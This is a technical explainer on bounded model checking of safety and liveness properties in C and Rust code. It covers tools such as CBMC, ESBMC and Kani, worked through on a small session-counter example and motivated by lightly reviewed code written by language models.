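# Bounded model checking of temporal safety properties in code written by language models: what a search for counterexamples certifies

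## Background: programs as state machines, rules about order, and solvers

Bounded model checking (BMC) is an automatic method for finding faults in circuits and programs. It takes a program, a rule the program should obey, and a depth k. A tool translates the statement "some run of this program breaks the rule within k steps" into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a run that breaks the rule. If there are none, no modelled run breaks the rule within k steps, but a longer run might.

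Chip makers adopted bounded model checking within about three years of its publication in 1999, and researchers later applied it to software. It now has a new use in checking code written by language models. These models write a large share of new code, and people read much of it lightly or not at all, so a checker that needs little human help is useful. How much such a check certifies depends on exactly how the tool defines a program, a run and a rule.

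### A program as a transition system

Suppose a small program manages a messaging session. It runs an endless loop, and on each pass it either idles or sends a message. Each send adds 1 to n, an 8-bit counter that starts at 0. Eight bits hold the values 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 resets n to 0, and the program then marks the session closed. The code never checks the mark before sending.

```
n = 0; closed = false
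loop forever:
    either idle
    or     send a message
           n = n + 1            (255 + 1 gives 0)
           if n == 0 then closed = true
```

The rule for this program is "never send when closed". The counter n starts at 0 and each send adds 1, so the 255th send takes it to 255. The 256th send returns n to 0 and closes the session. That send is still legal because the session was open when it began. The 257th send is the first to break the rule, and nothing in the code stops it. Idle passes change neither n nor the mark, so they can only delay the violation.

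A model checker represents this program as a *transition system*, which consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states within S, and a relation T containing every pair (s, s′) such that the program can go from s to s′ in one step. A state records everything that the program's future depends on. Here, that is the value of n and the mark, so there are 256 × 2 = 512 states. Only one is initial (n = 0, session open). From each state, the program can either idle, which returns it to the same state, or send, which moves it to the next value of n.

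A *run* is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and in which each pair of consecutive states belongs to T. A state is *reachable* if some run leads to it. All 512 states of the session program are reachable, but this is not typical. In *Bounded Model Checking*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) give the example of two processes that share a resource and must never be in their critical sections at the same time. Each process is either outside its critical section (0) or inside it (1). The system starts in state 00, can move to 01 or 10, and then returns to 00. No run reaches 11, where both processes are inside, so the design is safe. If the design also allowed a faulty step from 10 to 11, the run 00, 10, 11 would break the rule. Checking a rule of this kind means checking whether a bad state is reachable.

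The difficulty is the number of states. A circuit for an n-bit counter needs only about n gates and n memory cells, but it has 2ⁿ states. Widening the session program's counter from 8 bits to 32 would increase the program's states from 512 to more than eight billion. Parallel processes also multiply states, since n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. This is the *state explosion problem*, and most of the history of model checking consists of attempts to get around it.

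### How this differs from testing and from proof by hand

A tester runs the actual program on chosen inputs and checks the output. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes testing, which treats the program as a black box, from model checking, which starts from a transition system and explores it. If testers of the session program never sent more than 200 messages per session, every test would pass, however many they ran. A full exploration of the 512 states would find the fault. But a test exercises the real program on a real machine, while a model checker's verdict covers only the transition system it was given.

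Proof by hand is older and also covers every run. Robert Floyd published a method for proving programs correct in 1967, and Tony Hoare recast it in 1969. Lamport (2024) explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that such a proof amounts to an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, and somebody has to think of that condition. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that a short program could need a long proof and that the approach did not scale to large programs. Their alternative was to let a machine search the states. Clarke and Emerson published this idea in 1981, and Sifakis reached it independently in France.

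The search's second advantage is that when the rule fails, the tool can print the run that breaks it. Clarke thinks the importance of these counterexamples for debugging is impossible to overestimate, and says that some people use model checkers only to get them.

### Safety and liveness

"Never send when closed" is a *safety* property, which means it rules out something bad. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happen, for example "the session eventually closes". Leslie Lamport introduced both terms to the study of programs in 1977, borrowing them from Petri net theory. Exact definitions came several years later.

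Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with a program that stops repeating its last state forever. A property is then simply a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that nothing can repair. Writing σᵢ for the first i states of σ and β for an arbitrary infinite continuation:

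for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

The finite beginning σᵢ is a *bad prefix*. In the session program, the part of any run up to and including the 257th send is a bad prefix for the rule, since no later behaviour can undo that send.

Liveness is the opposite case, in which no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The session program violates the property "the session eventually closes" because its loop may idle forever. Only the entire infinite run violates the property, since even after a million idle passes, the session could still close if 256 sends followed.

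Many useful requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For example, the requirement that a program terminates with the right answer combines "it never terminates with a wrong answer" (safety) and "it terminates" (liveness).

A search of limited depth can refute a safety property by finding one finite run that violates it. To refute a liveness property in a finite system, the search must find a run that ends in a cycle, so that repeating the cycle gives an infinite run in which the good thing never happens. BMC can do both, though the safety case is simpler.

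A program can also satisfy a safety property trivially, by never taking the action that the property restricts. In the tutorial chapter *Liveness*, Lamport points out that an algorithm satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section. Similarly, a session program that only idled would satisfy "never send when closed".

### Four operators for talking about time

Rules about order are usually written in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). Each operator describes a run from some moment onward. In the examples below, *closed* is true whenever the mark is set, and *send* is true whenever the loop's next step is a send.

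| Operator | Name | True when | Example from the session program |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later moment | G ¬(send ∧ closed): never send when closed |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later moment | F closed: the session closes at some point |
| X p | next | p holds at the next moment | (n = 255 ∧ send) → X closed: a send at 255 closes the session |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that | ¬closed U send: a send happens, and the session is open until then |

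A program satisfies a formula if the formula holds on every run from an initial state. "Until" requires that q eventually happens, so the last example fails on the run that idles forever.

"Always" can be defined in terms of "eventually", because G p (p always holds) means the same as ¬F ¬p (p does not eventually fail). Model checkers can therefore check that p always holds by searching for a counterexample, a single run on which p eventually fails.

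*Send* describes a step, but the states of the session program contain only n and the mark. Adding a variable solves this problem. Lamport asserted in a 1977 paper that extra variables can turn any safety property into a condition on single states. In practice, a tool does this by adding a monitor, which is a small state machine, to the program.

### What SAT and SMT solvers do

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether any assignment makes it true. For example, setting b to true satisfies (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b), so the solver would return "satisfiable" and an assignment with b true. Adding a third condition, ¬b, makes the formula unsatisfiable, because b must then be false, which forces a to be true in the first condition and makes the second fail. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, too many to try one by one when n is large. Solvers instead pick a value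 for one variable, work out what that choice forces elsewhere, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but by 2003 solvers could handle practical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

An SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver accepts formulas that can also contain integers, arrays, floating-point numbers or bit-vectors, which are fixed-width binary numbers of the kind a processor uses. The choice of theory can change the answer. For example, n + 1 = 0 has no solution over the non-negative integers, but over 8-bit vectors it has one, n = 255, which is the moment when the session closes. A SAT solver can handle the 8-bit constraint only after a translation replaces n with eight true/false variables and the addition with a circuit.

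CBMC, a widely used checker for C programs, relies mainly on SAT, while the related tool ESBMC uses SMT solvers throughout. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, argue that keeping arithmetic in its own theory gives smaller formulas that can be solved faster. Cordeiro is ESBMC's lead developer, so this is the developers' own case for their design.

### How bounded model checking began

The first model checkers listed states one by one and could handle a few million. Around 1990, *symbolic* model checking replaced the list with a formula. If a system with two true/false variables v₁ and v₂ can be in states 11, 01 and 10, the formula v₁ ∨ v₂ describes all three. Tools stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that give each Boolean function a single standard form, which let them handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states.

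Memory then became the limit, because a BDD can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Its size also depends on the order of the variables. Finding a good order often took manual work, and for many functions none exists.

In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed checking programs without computing the full set of reachable states. They fixed a length k, wrote a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of that length exists, and gave it to a SAT solver. If the solver found no solution, they increased k and tried again. AI planning researchers were already using SAT solvers in much the same way to look for plans of limited length.

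Biere and colleagues ran one of their tests on a 16-bit multiplier circuit. A SAT-based tool checked all sixteen output bits in 1,066 seconds and never used more than 5 megabytes of memory. One BDD-based checker ran for more than 17 hours on the eighth bit, and an improved version used more than a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. The comparison somewhat favors the SAT-based method, because they had deliberately picked circuits on which BDDs do badly.

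Another test used a circuit that shares a resource among up to 15 users. In a version with a deliberate fault, the SAT-based tools found a counterexample for 15 users within about a second, using at most 3 megabytes, while the improved BDD-based checker took 1,429 seconds and 702 megabytes. On the correct version, the SAT-based tools could show that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed, but they could not verify the circuit completely because they had no limit on how long a counterexample might be.

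The method still has that asymmetry. In its 2003 survey, the group acknowledged that BMC cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases, and described it as an addition to the older tools. The exception is when someone knows a completeness threshold, a depth beyond which no first violation can occur. CBMC brought the method from circuits to software. The 2018 award of the main conference on computer-aided verification went jointly to the inventors of BMC and to Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda, who had worked with Clarke to extend it to programs, according to JKU's *Bounded Model Checking* page, which Biere's former group in Linz maintains.

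### Code that nobody has read

The recent demand comes from how people now write software. ITPro reported a survey by Sonar, which sells code-review tools, in which 72% of developers used AI tools every day and AI helped to write up to 42% of the code they committed. Of these developers, 96% did not fully trust that such code worked correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing. Sonar has an interest in that finding, but records from public projects suggest the same.

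Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that AI agents had opened on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Many of the rest had reviews only from other AI agents, so roughly 84% had no recorded human reviewer. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent (such as an order to fix a formatting failure) rather than reviews.

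The agents are not to blame for all of this. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare both kinds of author, their counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones, so thin review seems to be normal in those projects whoever writes the code. GitHub's records are an imperfect guide, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes of its own data from 2,860 repositories, because they miss discussions held elsewhere and show little about how carefully anybody read. Still, if careful reading was already scarce, a faster supply of code leaves less of it for each change.

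The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The language model would write both the program and the proof, and a small, trusted proof checker would reject any invalid proof, so it wouldn't matter if the model sometimes wrote nonsense.

BMC requires less than that. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works directly on existing source code, without requiring a separate formal model, a hand-guided proof or a set of invariants. Tools such as CBMC for C and Kani for Rust check for memory errors and arithmetic overflow by default, and developers can add their own rules. This makes BMC easy to add to a process that generates code continuously. However, its guarantee holds only up to the chosen bound and under the assumptions made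 about the program's environment. For example, a check of the session program that stops after 200 sends finds no errors, but it doesn't cover later sends.

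## Turning the rule and the program into one formula

A solver accepts only formulas. To use one on the session program, a tool first turns the rule "never send when closed" into a condition on single states. It then builds a formula whose solutions are exactly the program's runs of up to k steps that break this condition.

### From a rule to a monitor

The general method for checking a rule in temporal logic uses a *Büchi automaton*, a state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. The tool builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the rule, and makes it move in step with the program. A violation is a run on which the automaton keeps returning to an accepting state, so the tool has to search for cycles.

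Safety properties don't need this, because every violation has a bad prefix. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, first presented in 1999, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) use an automaton that reads finite runs and accepts bad prefixes. Once the automaton moves in step with the program, the tool only has to check whether the pair can reach an accepting state. Any run that reaches one is a finite error trace.

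Such an automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula if it has to accept every bad prefix, and some prefixes are hard to recognize as bad. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which means that at every moment either p holds or q is both true and false at the next moment. The second option is impossible, so a single state without p is already a bad prefix, but the automaton can accept it there only if its construction has detected the contradiction. They therefore use an automaton that accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating run. For the formulas people are likely to write, this is no harder to build than the ordinary Büchi automaton. For unusual formulas, it may accept slightly after the violation, in which case a bounded search needs a slightly larger k.

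The monitor for the session program has two states, OK and ERROR, and starts in OK. It stays there while the program idles or sends in an open session. If the program sends while the closed mark is set, the monitor moves to ERROR and stays there. Two states are enough because the program already records whether the session is closed. Without that mark, the monitor would need a third state to record that the session had closed.

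In code, the monitor is one extra variable and an assertion, which is a statement that a condition must hold at that point:

```
n = 0; closed = false; error = false
loop forever:
    either idle
    or     if closed then error = true
           send a message
           n = n + 1            (255 + 1 gives 0)
           if n == 0 then closed = true
    assert not error
```

The rule about the order of events has become a rule about single states, G ¬error, but this doubles the number of combinations of values the variables can take, from 512 to 1,024. The program can reach 513 of these. The session is open in 256 of them and has just closed in one, and the error has occurred in the other 256.

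C programmers can write monitors like this by hand, and CBMC is meant to be used this way, since it takes assertions instead of temporal formulas. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives an example in which a variable records whether the program holds a lock. The function that takes the lock first asserts that it is free, and the function that releases it first asserts that it is held. Together, the two assertions require taking and releasing to alternate.

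### Temporal formulas over C programs

Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues automated this step for ESBMC in *Model checking LTL properties over ANSI-C programs with bounded traces* (2013). The user writes a temporal formula whose basic statements are C expressions over the program's global variables. For example, G({pressed} → F{charge > min}) means that whenever somebody presses the button, the charge eventually exceeds the minimum. The tool negates the formula, converts the result to a Büchi automaton and writes the automaton out as C code.

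Next, the tool searches the program for assignments to any variable in the formula. After each assignment, it inserts code that re-evaluates the expression and runs the monitor for one step. When the automaton has several possible moves, the C code picks one arbitrarily, and an assumption discards any choice that the program's current values rule out. The solver covers all the remaining choices, so the tool doesn't have to convert the automaton to a deterministic one, which could be much larger.

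Under this design, "next" refers to the moment after the next update of a variable in the formula, which may be many instructions later. A relation between variables can also fail briefly in a correct program. For example, if i + j should always equal a count, the equation is false between the update of i and the update of the count. Morse and colleagues therefore add a flag that suspends the rule during updates.

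A more serious limitation is that the tool, as Morse and colleagues described it, misses assignments through pointers. If a program changes the charge through a pointer, the monitor doesn't run and the tool can miss the violation. They accepted this because their target, embedded software, tends not to write through pointers, but ordinary C code routinely does.

### Liveness needs a run that repeats

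A counterexample to "the session eventually closes" is an infinite run, so an error state can't represent it. A formula of limited length can describe such a run only if the run ends in a cycle.

Biere and colleagues therefore add a loop condition, which says that the program can step from the last state sₖ back to some state sₗ, where l is at most k. The states before sₗ form a lead-in, and the program can repeat the states from sₗ to sₖ forever. A counterexample to F p is then a solution of

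I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [T(sₖ, s₀) ∨ … ∨ T(sₖ, sₖ)] ∧ ¬p(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬p(sₖ).

The formula for the session program has a solution at k = 0. The program can idle in its initial state, which returns it to the same state, so that state and the step back to itself form a complete counterexample. The tool can leave out the loop condition for a safety property.

Real programs may not return to exactly the same state within a short run, because a clock or a counter has usually changed. For ESBMC, Morse and colleagues cut the run at the bound, assume that its last state lasts forever, and evaluate the formula on the result, rather than look for a repeated state. Because this is partly a guess, their tool has four verdicts: true, presumably true, presumably false and false.

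Whether ESBMC returns "presumably true" or "presumably false" can depend heavily on where the bound cuts off the run. One test program from Morse and colleagues adds 1 to i forever. It obeys the rule that whenever i is even, i is divisible by three then or later. As the bound rose from 1 to 12, ESBMC returned each verdict six times. Morse and colleagues suggest raising the bound and checking whether "presumably true" keeps recurring.

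They also tried the method on about 3,500 lines of firmware for a pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood. For four of the five liveness rules, the tool gave the expected verdict at every bound tested, both on the original code and on versions with a planted fault. The fault planted for the fifth rule merged three key presses into one. The tool returned "presumably true" at bounds 1, 4 and 10, because each of those runs happened to end just after a press that registered, and it found the fault only at bound 20. *Applying symbolic bounded model checking to the 2012 RERS greybox challenge* (Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2014) reports that ESBMC solved about 700 properties using this method together with ordinary reachability checks, but came last in the competition.

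One way around these difficulties is to replace "eventually" with "within n steps". This gives a safety property, which a monitor can check by counting the steps and entering its error state when the count passes n. However, the new rule is stricter, because a program that responds one step late violates it. The counterexample doesn't show whether the response was late or would never have come. The search also has to go more than n steps deep before it can find any violation.

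For a finite system the replacement can, in principle, be exact. Biere and colleagues show that every run eventually reaches p if and only if there is some k such that every run reaches p within k steps. But the user may not know k, and it need not exist if the rule relies on a fairness assumption. Suppose the session program may idle for any finite number of steps but not forever. It will eventually close, but for any n it may idle n times first, so "closes within n steps" is false for every n.

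### The formula

For a safety property p, such as "error is false", the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ)].

Each sᵢ is a separate set of variables that describes the program after i steps. I(s₀) requires s₀ to be an initial state, and the k copies of T require each later state to follow from the one before. The bracket requires p to fail in at least one of the k + 1 states, so the solutions are exactly the k-step runs that violate p.

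In the session program, a state consists of the counter n, the mark c (closed) and the monitor's variable e (error). It helps to add a variable x for each step, equal to 1 if the program sends and 0 if it idles. With 8-bit addition, the formula for k = 2 is the conjunction of these lines:

```
initial state   n₀ = 0,  ¬c₀,  ¬e₀

first step      n₁ = n₀ + x₀
                c₁ ↔ c₀ ∨ (x₀ = 1 ∧ n₀ = 255)
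                e₁ ↔ e₀ ∨ (x₀ = 1 ∧ c₀)

second step     n₂ = n₁ + x₁
                c₂ ↔ c₁ ∨ (x₁ = 1 ∧ n₁ = 255)
                e₂ ↔ e₁ ∨ (x₁ = 1 ∧ c₁)

violation       e₀ ∨ e₁ ∨ e₂
```

This formula has no solution. The first line makes e₀ false. For e₁ to be true, the session must be closed at the start, but c₀ is false. For e₂ to be true, c₁ must be true, which requires n₀ = 255, but n₀ is 0. So no run breaks the rule within two steps.

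The formula is unsatisfiable for every k below 257. At k = 257, there are 2²⁵⁷ patterns of sending and idling, and only the one in which every x is 1 satisfies the formula.

A tool that raises k by one each time has already ruled out violations in the earlier states, so it only has to test the last one. In the session program, testing the last state is always enough, because the error variable stays true once it becomes true.

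### From source code to equations

In principle, a C program is also a transition system, whose state consists of the values of all its variables and each thread's position in the code. CBMC transforms the program text into a loop-free program that covers the runs within the bound, then turns that program into equations, without ever writing out I and T for the transition system. ESBMC, which began as a fork of a 2008 version of CBMC, takes the same general approach.

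The front end reduces the source language to a few kinds of instruction. CBMC translates C into a *GOTO program*, in which conditional jumps replace every if, switch and loop. It replaces a call through a function pointer with a list of cases, one for each function whose type fits. It also inserts assertions before operations that could go wrong, such as array accesses and divisions.

Kani produces the same kind of GOTO program from Rust and passes it to CBMC. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kani* that the tool starts from an intermediate form inside the Rust compiler. The lower-level code that the compiler produces later no longer records some facts about types, such as that a true/false value can only be 0 or 1.

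The tool then removes the loops by copying their bodies. With a bound of two, it replaces "while (condition) body" with:

```
if (condition) {
    body
    if (condition) {
        body
    }
}
```

The nested ifs allow the loop to end early. After the last copy, CBMC assumes that the loop has finished, which drops all longer runs. If the user asks for an unwinding assertion, CBMC instead checks that the loop has finished. It copies the bodies of recursive functions in the same way.

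Next comes *single static assignment* form. In a program, y can be 5 now and 6 later, but in a formula y has a single value. The tool therefore creates a new variable for each assignment. It also records, in a guard, the condition under which the program reaches that assignment. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate CBMC on a function that is meant to return the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. In simplified form, the translation looks like this:

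```
int y = x;          y₁ = x₁
if (x < 0)          g₁ = (x₁ < 0)
    y = -x;         y₂ = -x₁
return y;           y₃ = y₂ if g₁ is true, otherwise y₁
```

The most negative 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart in 32 bits, so negating it overflows. With overflow checks on, CBMC inserts, before the negation, an assertion that x doesn't have this value. It then adds to the equations the condition that the assertion fails, g₁ ∧ x₁ = −2,147,483,648. The resulting formula had 221 true/false variables and 203 clauses, and the solver found the faulty input in about 4 milliseconds.

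If a program contains many assertions, the formula requires at least one of them to fail. It has the same structure as the formula for transition systems. The equations replace I and the copies of T, and the condition that at least one assertion fails replaces the bracket at the end.

Encoding pointers requires a model of memory. In the demonstration, CBMC represented a 64-bit pointer as 8 bits that identify an object and 56 bits that give a position inside it, a split that users can change. To check an access, the tool tests whether the object still exists and whether the position lies within it. If a pointer could refer to any of several objects, the equations must cover each one, so code with many pointers tends to produce large formulas.

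Both tools simplify the equations before they call a solver. According to *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023), ESBMC works out constant values in advance and removes unnecessary instructions. Kroening and colleagues compared 22 versions of CBMC released between 2011 and 2020, and attribute the largest speed gains mainly to better simplification at this stage.

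The last step translates the equations into bits and circuits for a SAT solver, as CBMC normally does, or into SMT, as ESBMC does. One reason ESBMC uses SMT is that the formulas are smaller. Another, given by Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva in *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software*, is that translating to bits loses information about the program that a solver could have used to narrow its search. The choice of SMT theory still matters, because if the program's integers are modelled as unbounded, the search won't find the session program's fault at any bound.

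### Steps, loop passes and thread switches

In the formula for the session program, one step was a whole pass of the loop. If each statement counts as a step instead, a pass that sends takes at least four steps, so the illegal send lies more than a thousand steps deep. CBMC has one option that limits the number of program steps along any path and another that limits the number of passes through each loop. To interpret the bound k, the user therefore needs to know which of the two it limits.

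Most bounded model checkers for software limit the number of passes through each loop. They check code outside loops in full, and a program without loops or recursion needs no bound. The user can set a separate limit for each loop, but the limits multiply when loops are nested. If two nested loops are each allowed ten passes, the formula contains a hundred copies of the inner loop's body.

CBMC requires a limit of 101 for a loop that runs 100 times, because the program checks the loop condition once more before leaving the loop. When the number of passes is evident from the code, as it is here, CBMC can work out the limit itself.

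Checking one more pass through a loop can reveal a fault. In the lock example of Kroening and colleagues, CBMC finds no failure with a bound of one, but finds an assertion failure with a bound of two. The program keeps an unsigned counter of locks taken and subtracts 1 from it on every pass, even if it took no lock. If the program skips the lock on the first pass, the counter wraps from 0 to its largest value. On the second pass the counter is not zero, so the program releases a lock it doesn't hold.

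CBMC unwinds each loop to a fixed limit. Other tools start with a low limit and increase it. CPAchecker, for example, has a mode that starts at 0 and adds 1 after each round, according to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024). ESBMC has a similar mode.

Programs with several threads need another limit, because the result can depend on how the scheduler interleaves them. Two threads of ten statements each can interleave in 184,756 ways. ESBMC can limit the number of *context switches*, the points at which one thread stops and another continues. According to ESBMC's project page, the tool normally explores the interleavings one by one, with a separate symbolic execution for each, but can also put them all into a single formula. CBMC instead adds constraints on the order in which threads read and write shared variables.

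Suppose two threads update a bank balance without a lock. Both read the old balance, and whichever writes last erases the other's update. For this to happen, the scheduler must switch away from one thread between its read and its write, then switch back. A search that allows only one switch will miss the fault, however many loop passes it allows.

Each additional switch makes the check much slower. Morse and colleagues checked a model of a bicycle computer with about 150 lines of code and several threads. To check the rule that the recorded distance never becomes negative, with two passes per loop, ESBMC took 1 second with a limit of one switch, 34 seconds with two and 379 seconds with three. By default, ESBMC considered switches only between whole C statements and assumed that all threads see writes to memory in the same order, neither of which real processors guarantee.

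### What makes a formula expensive

The formula grows much more slowly than the number of states. Biere and colleagues give its size as proportional to the length of the rule, the bound k and the size of the program's description. Widening the session program's counter to 32 bits would give it billions of states but make each copy of the step relation only about four times as long. However, the first illegal send would then be number 4,294,967,297, and a bound high enough to reach it would require a formula with that many copies, which is infeasible.

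In software, function calls also make the formula grow. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, point out that if a loop is unrolled N times in a function called K times, its body appears N × K times in the formula. On their synthetic benchmark, ESBMC took 42 seconds for N = 10 and K = 10. Doubling N to 20 pushed it past the 120-second limit, so it took at least 2.8 times as long.

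They also checked code from ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Its loops run over 256 coefficients. ESBMC exceeded the 600-second limit, and CBMC used 599.7 seconds. Wang and colleagues avoid the copies with function contracts, which let a tool check each function once and replace calls to it with a summary.

Solving time depends at least as much on the operations in each copy as on size. Delmas and colleagues used Kani to check a function from Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop runs at most 93 times, so they set the bound to 94. Kani had not produced a result after an hour. The session program needs 257 copies of its loop body, but each copy only adds 1 to an 8-bit number. Firecracker's function computes a 64-bit remainder in each copy, which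 requires a far larger circuit.

The pulse oximeter tests show that the time and memory needed for checking can rise abruptly. For most rules, ESBMC's time increased roughly in line with the bound. A rule about a key press, checked on a file of 856 lines, took 3 seconds at bound 20. But a rule that an index must stay within its buffer, checked on a file of only 145 lines, took 1 second at bound 1 and 934 seconds at bound 4. At bound 10, ESBMC used up the computer's 12 gigabytes of memory. Morse and colleagues attribute this to the large number of arbitrary choices in that part of the code.

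Planting a fault in the same file cut the time for the check at bound 4 from 934 seconds to 4. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one violating run, but it has to rule out every possible violating run before it can report that there is none. Checks of correct code can therefore be much slower than checks of faulty code, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check every change automatically.

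The choice of method and solver also matters. Biere and colleagues found little correlation between which problems are hard for SAT solvers and which are hard for the older BDD-based checkers. Dantas and colleagues explain that ESBMC supports several SMT solvers because none is best on every kind of problem. Users often have to run a check to find out whether it will finish.

These computing demands also limit current experiments with language models. In *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues had a language model translate Python programs into C so that ESBMC could check them. They kept the programs to between 15 and 50 lines, with bounded loops and fixed-size data structures, because ESBMC took impractically long to check anything larger.

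## What a counterexample establishes, and how false ones are caught

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns values that satisfy it, and the tool turns them back into a run of the program. A run that breaks the rule within k steps still breaks it at any larger bound. But the run is of the program's model, which may allow inputs or return values that never occur in the real program.

### Reading the solver's answer as a run

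A SAT solver's answer is a list of true/false values. While building the formula, the tool records which of these variables stand for which part of the program at which step, so it can reverse the translation. For the session program at k = 257, eight of the values make up each counter nᵢ, and others give the closed mark, the error variable and the choice to send or idle. The formula has a single solution:

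| Pass | n before | Session before | Action | n after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | open | send | 1 | false |
| 2 | 1 | open | send | 2 | false |
| 3 to 254 | 2 to 253 | open | send | 3 to 254 | false |
| 255 | 254 | open | send | 255 | false |
| 256 | 255 | open | send | 0 | false |
| 257 | 0 | closed | send | 1 | true |

The inputs of this run are the 257 choices to send. Everything else in the table follows from them.

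For a C program, the tool goes through the equations in program order and skips each assignment whose guard is false. In the absolute-value example, the faulty input makes the guard g₁ true, so the run includes the negation. For a program with several threads, the trace must also give the order in which they run. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC's traces therefore contain the variable assignments, the sequence of statements and the thread schedule.

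Other counterexamples can include unnecessary passes. With a bound of 300, the session program has 43 more passes than it needs to reach the violation, so the solver may return a run that idles 43 times at arbitrary points. This run is just as valid, but the reader has to work out which passes matter. A tool that raises the bound by one each time finds a shortest counterexample first.

### Why the bound doesn't matter here

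The rule "never send when closed" is a claim about every run, so one exception refutes it. Whether a run is an exception depends only on its own states and steps, not on how far the tool searched. Such a run is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of it can satisfy the rule.

Unrolling can't create a false run either, because cutting off a loop at the bound removes runs from the formula and adds none.

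A counterexample to a liveness property is conclusive only if the run ends in a cycle, like the "lasso" that *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes for programs that fail to terminate. ESBMC's "presumably false" verdict is weaker evidence of a violation because it doesn't require such a cycle.

### Replaying the run

A developer can often check a counterexample by running the program. For the session program, a short test can send 257 messages and look at the closed mark before each one. If the compiled program sends while the session is closed, the fault is real, even if the solver has a bug or the tool translated the code incorrectly. The test follows only one of the 2²⁵⁷ patterns that the solver had to search.

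In *Tests from Witnesses*, Beyer, Dangl and colleagues (2018) proposed generating such tests automatically. They argued that industry had been slow to adopt verification tools partly because the tools fitted poorly into developers' work, whereas every developer knows how to use a test.

A counterexample can be real even if replaying it shows no fault. A read just past the end of an array may return a stray value without crashing, so testers usually compile the program with sanitizers, which insert checks for such errors. A fault that depends on thread timing may appear only if the replay follows the exact thread schedule.

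### Violation witnesses

Verification tools make mistakes. Of the 72 verifiers in the overall category of the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) from 2018 to 2023, just 6 gave only valid results, according to the lecture slides of Masaryk University's *IA159 Formal Methods for Software Analysis*. The competition therefore asks a tool that reports a violation to supply a *violation witness*, which describes the faulty run in a shared format. Separate programs called validators then check the witness.

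*Software Verification Witnesses 2.0* (Ayaziová, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current witness format for C programs. A witness lists waypoints that the run must pass, such as "takes this branch" or "this variable equals 1 here", ending where the violation occurs. It can also list waypoints that the run must avoid. The witness is valid if at least one run that breaks the rule fits the description.

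Their example resembles the session program. A loop reads up to 255 numbers and adds them to an 8-bit sum s, and the program reports an error if s ends up smaller than v, the last number read. The witness records only that the run enters the loop twice, leaves it, and reaches the error. It contains no input values, so the validator has to find some. The numbers 255 and 1 would work, because their sum wraps round to 0, which is smaller than 1.

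A less precise description of a counterexample leaves the validator more work. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a newer exchange format, specifies that a counterexample should be given as a concrete run whenever possible, so that the validator can execute it instead of reasoning about a set of runs. Witnesses for C programs can also be precise. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* shows one in which two assumed values leave a single path through the program.

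Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that a verifier earns one point for finding a real violation, but in the regular categories only if a validator confirms the witness. It loses 16 points for a false alarm. A verifier may use 15 minutes of processor time per task, and a validator may use a minute and a half per violation witness. In the final round, the verifiers ran about 1.07 million times and used nine years of processor time, and the validators ran 24 million times and used eight years. That averages roughly four and a half minutes per verification run and ten seconds per validation run, although the second figure also covers witnesses for correct programs.

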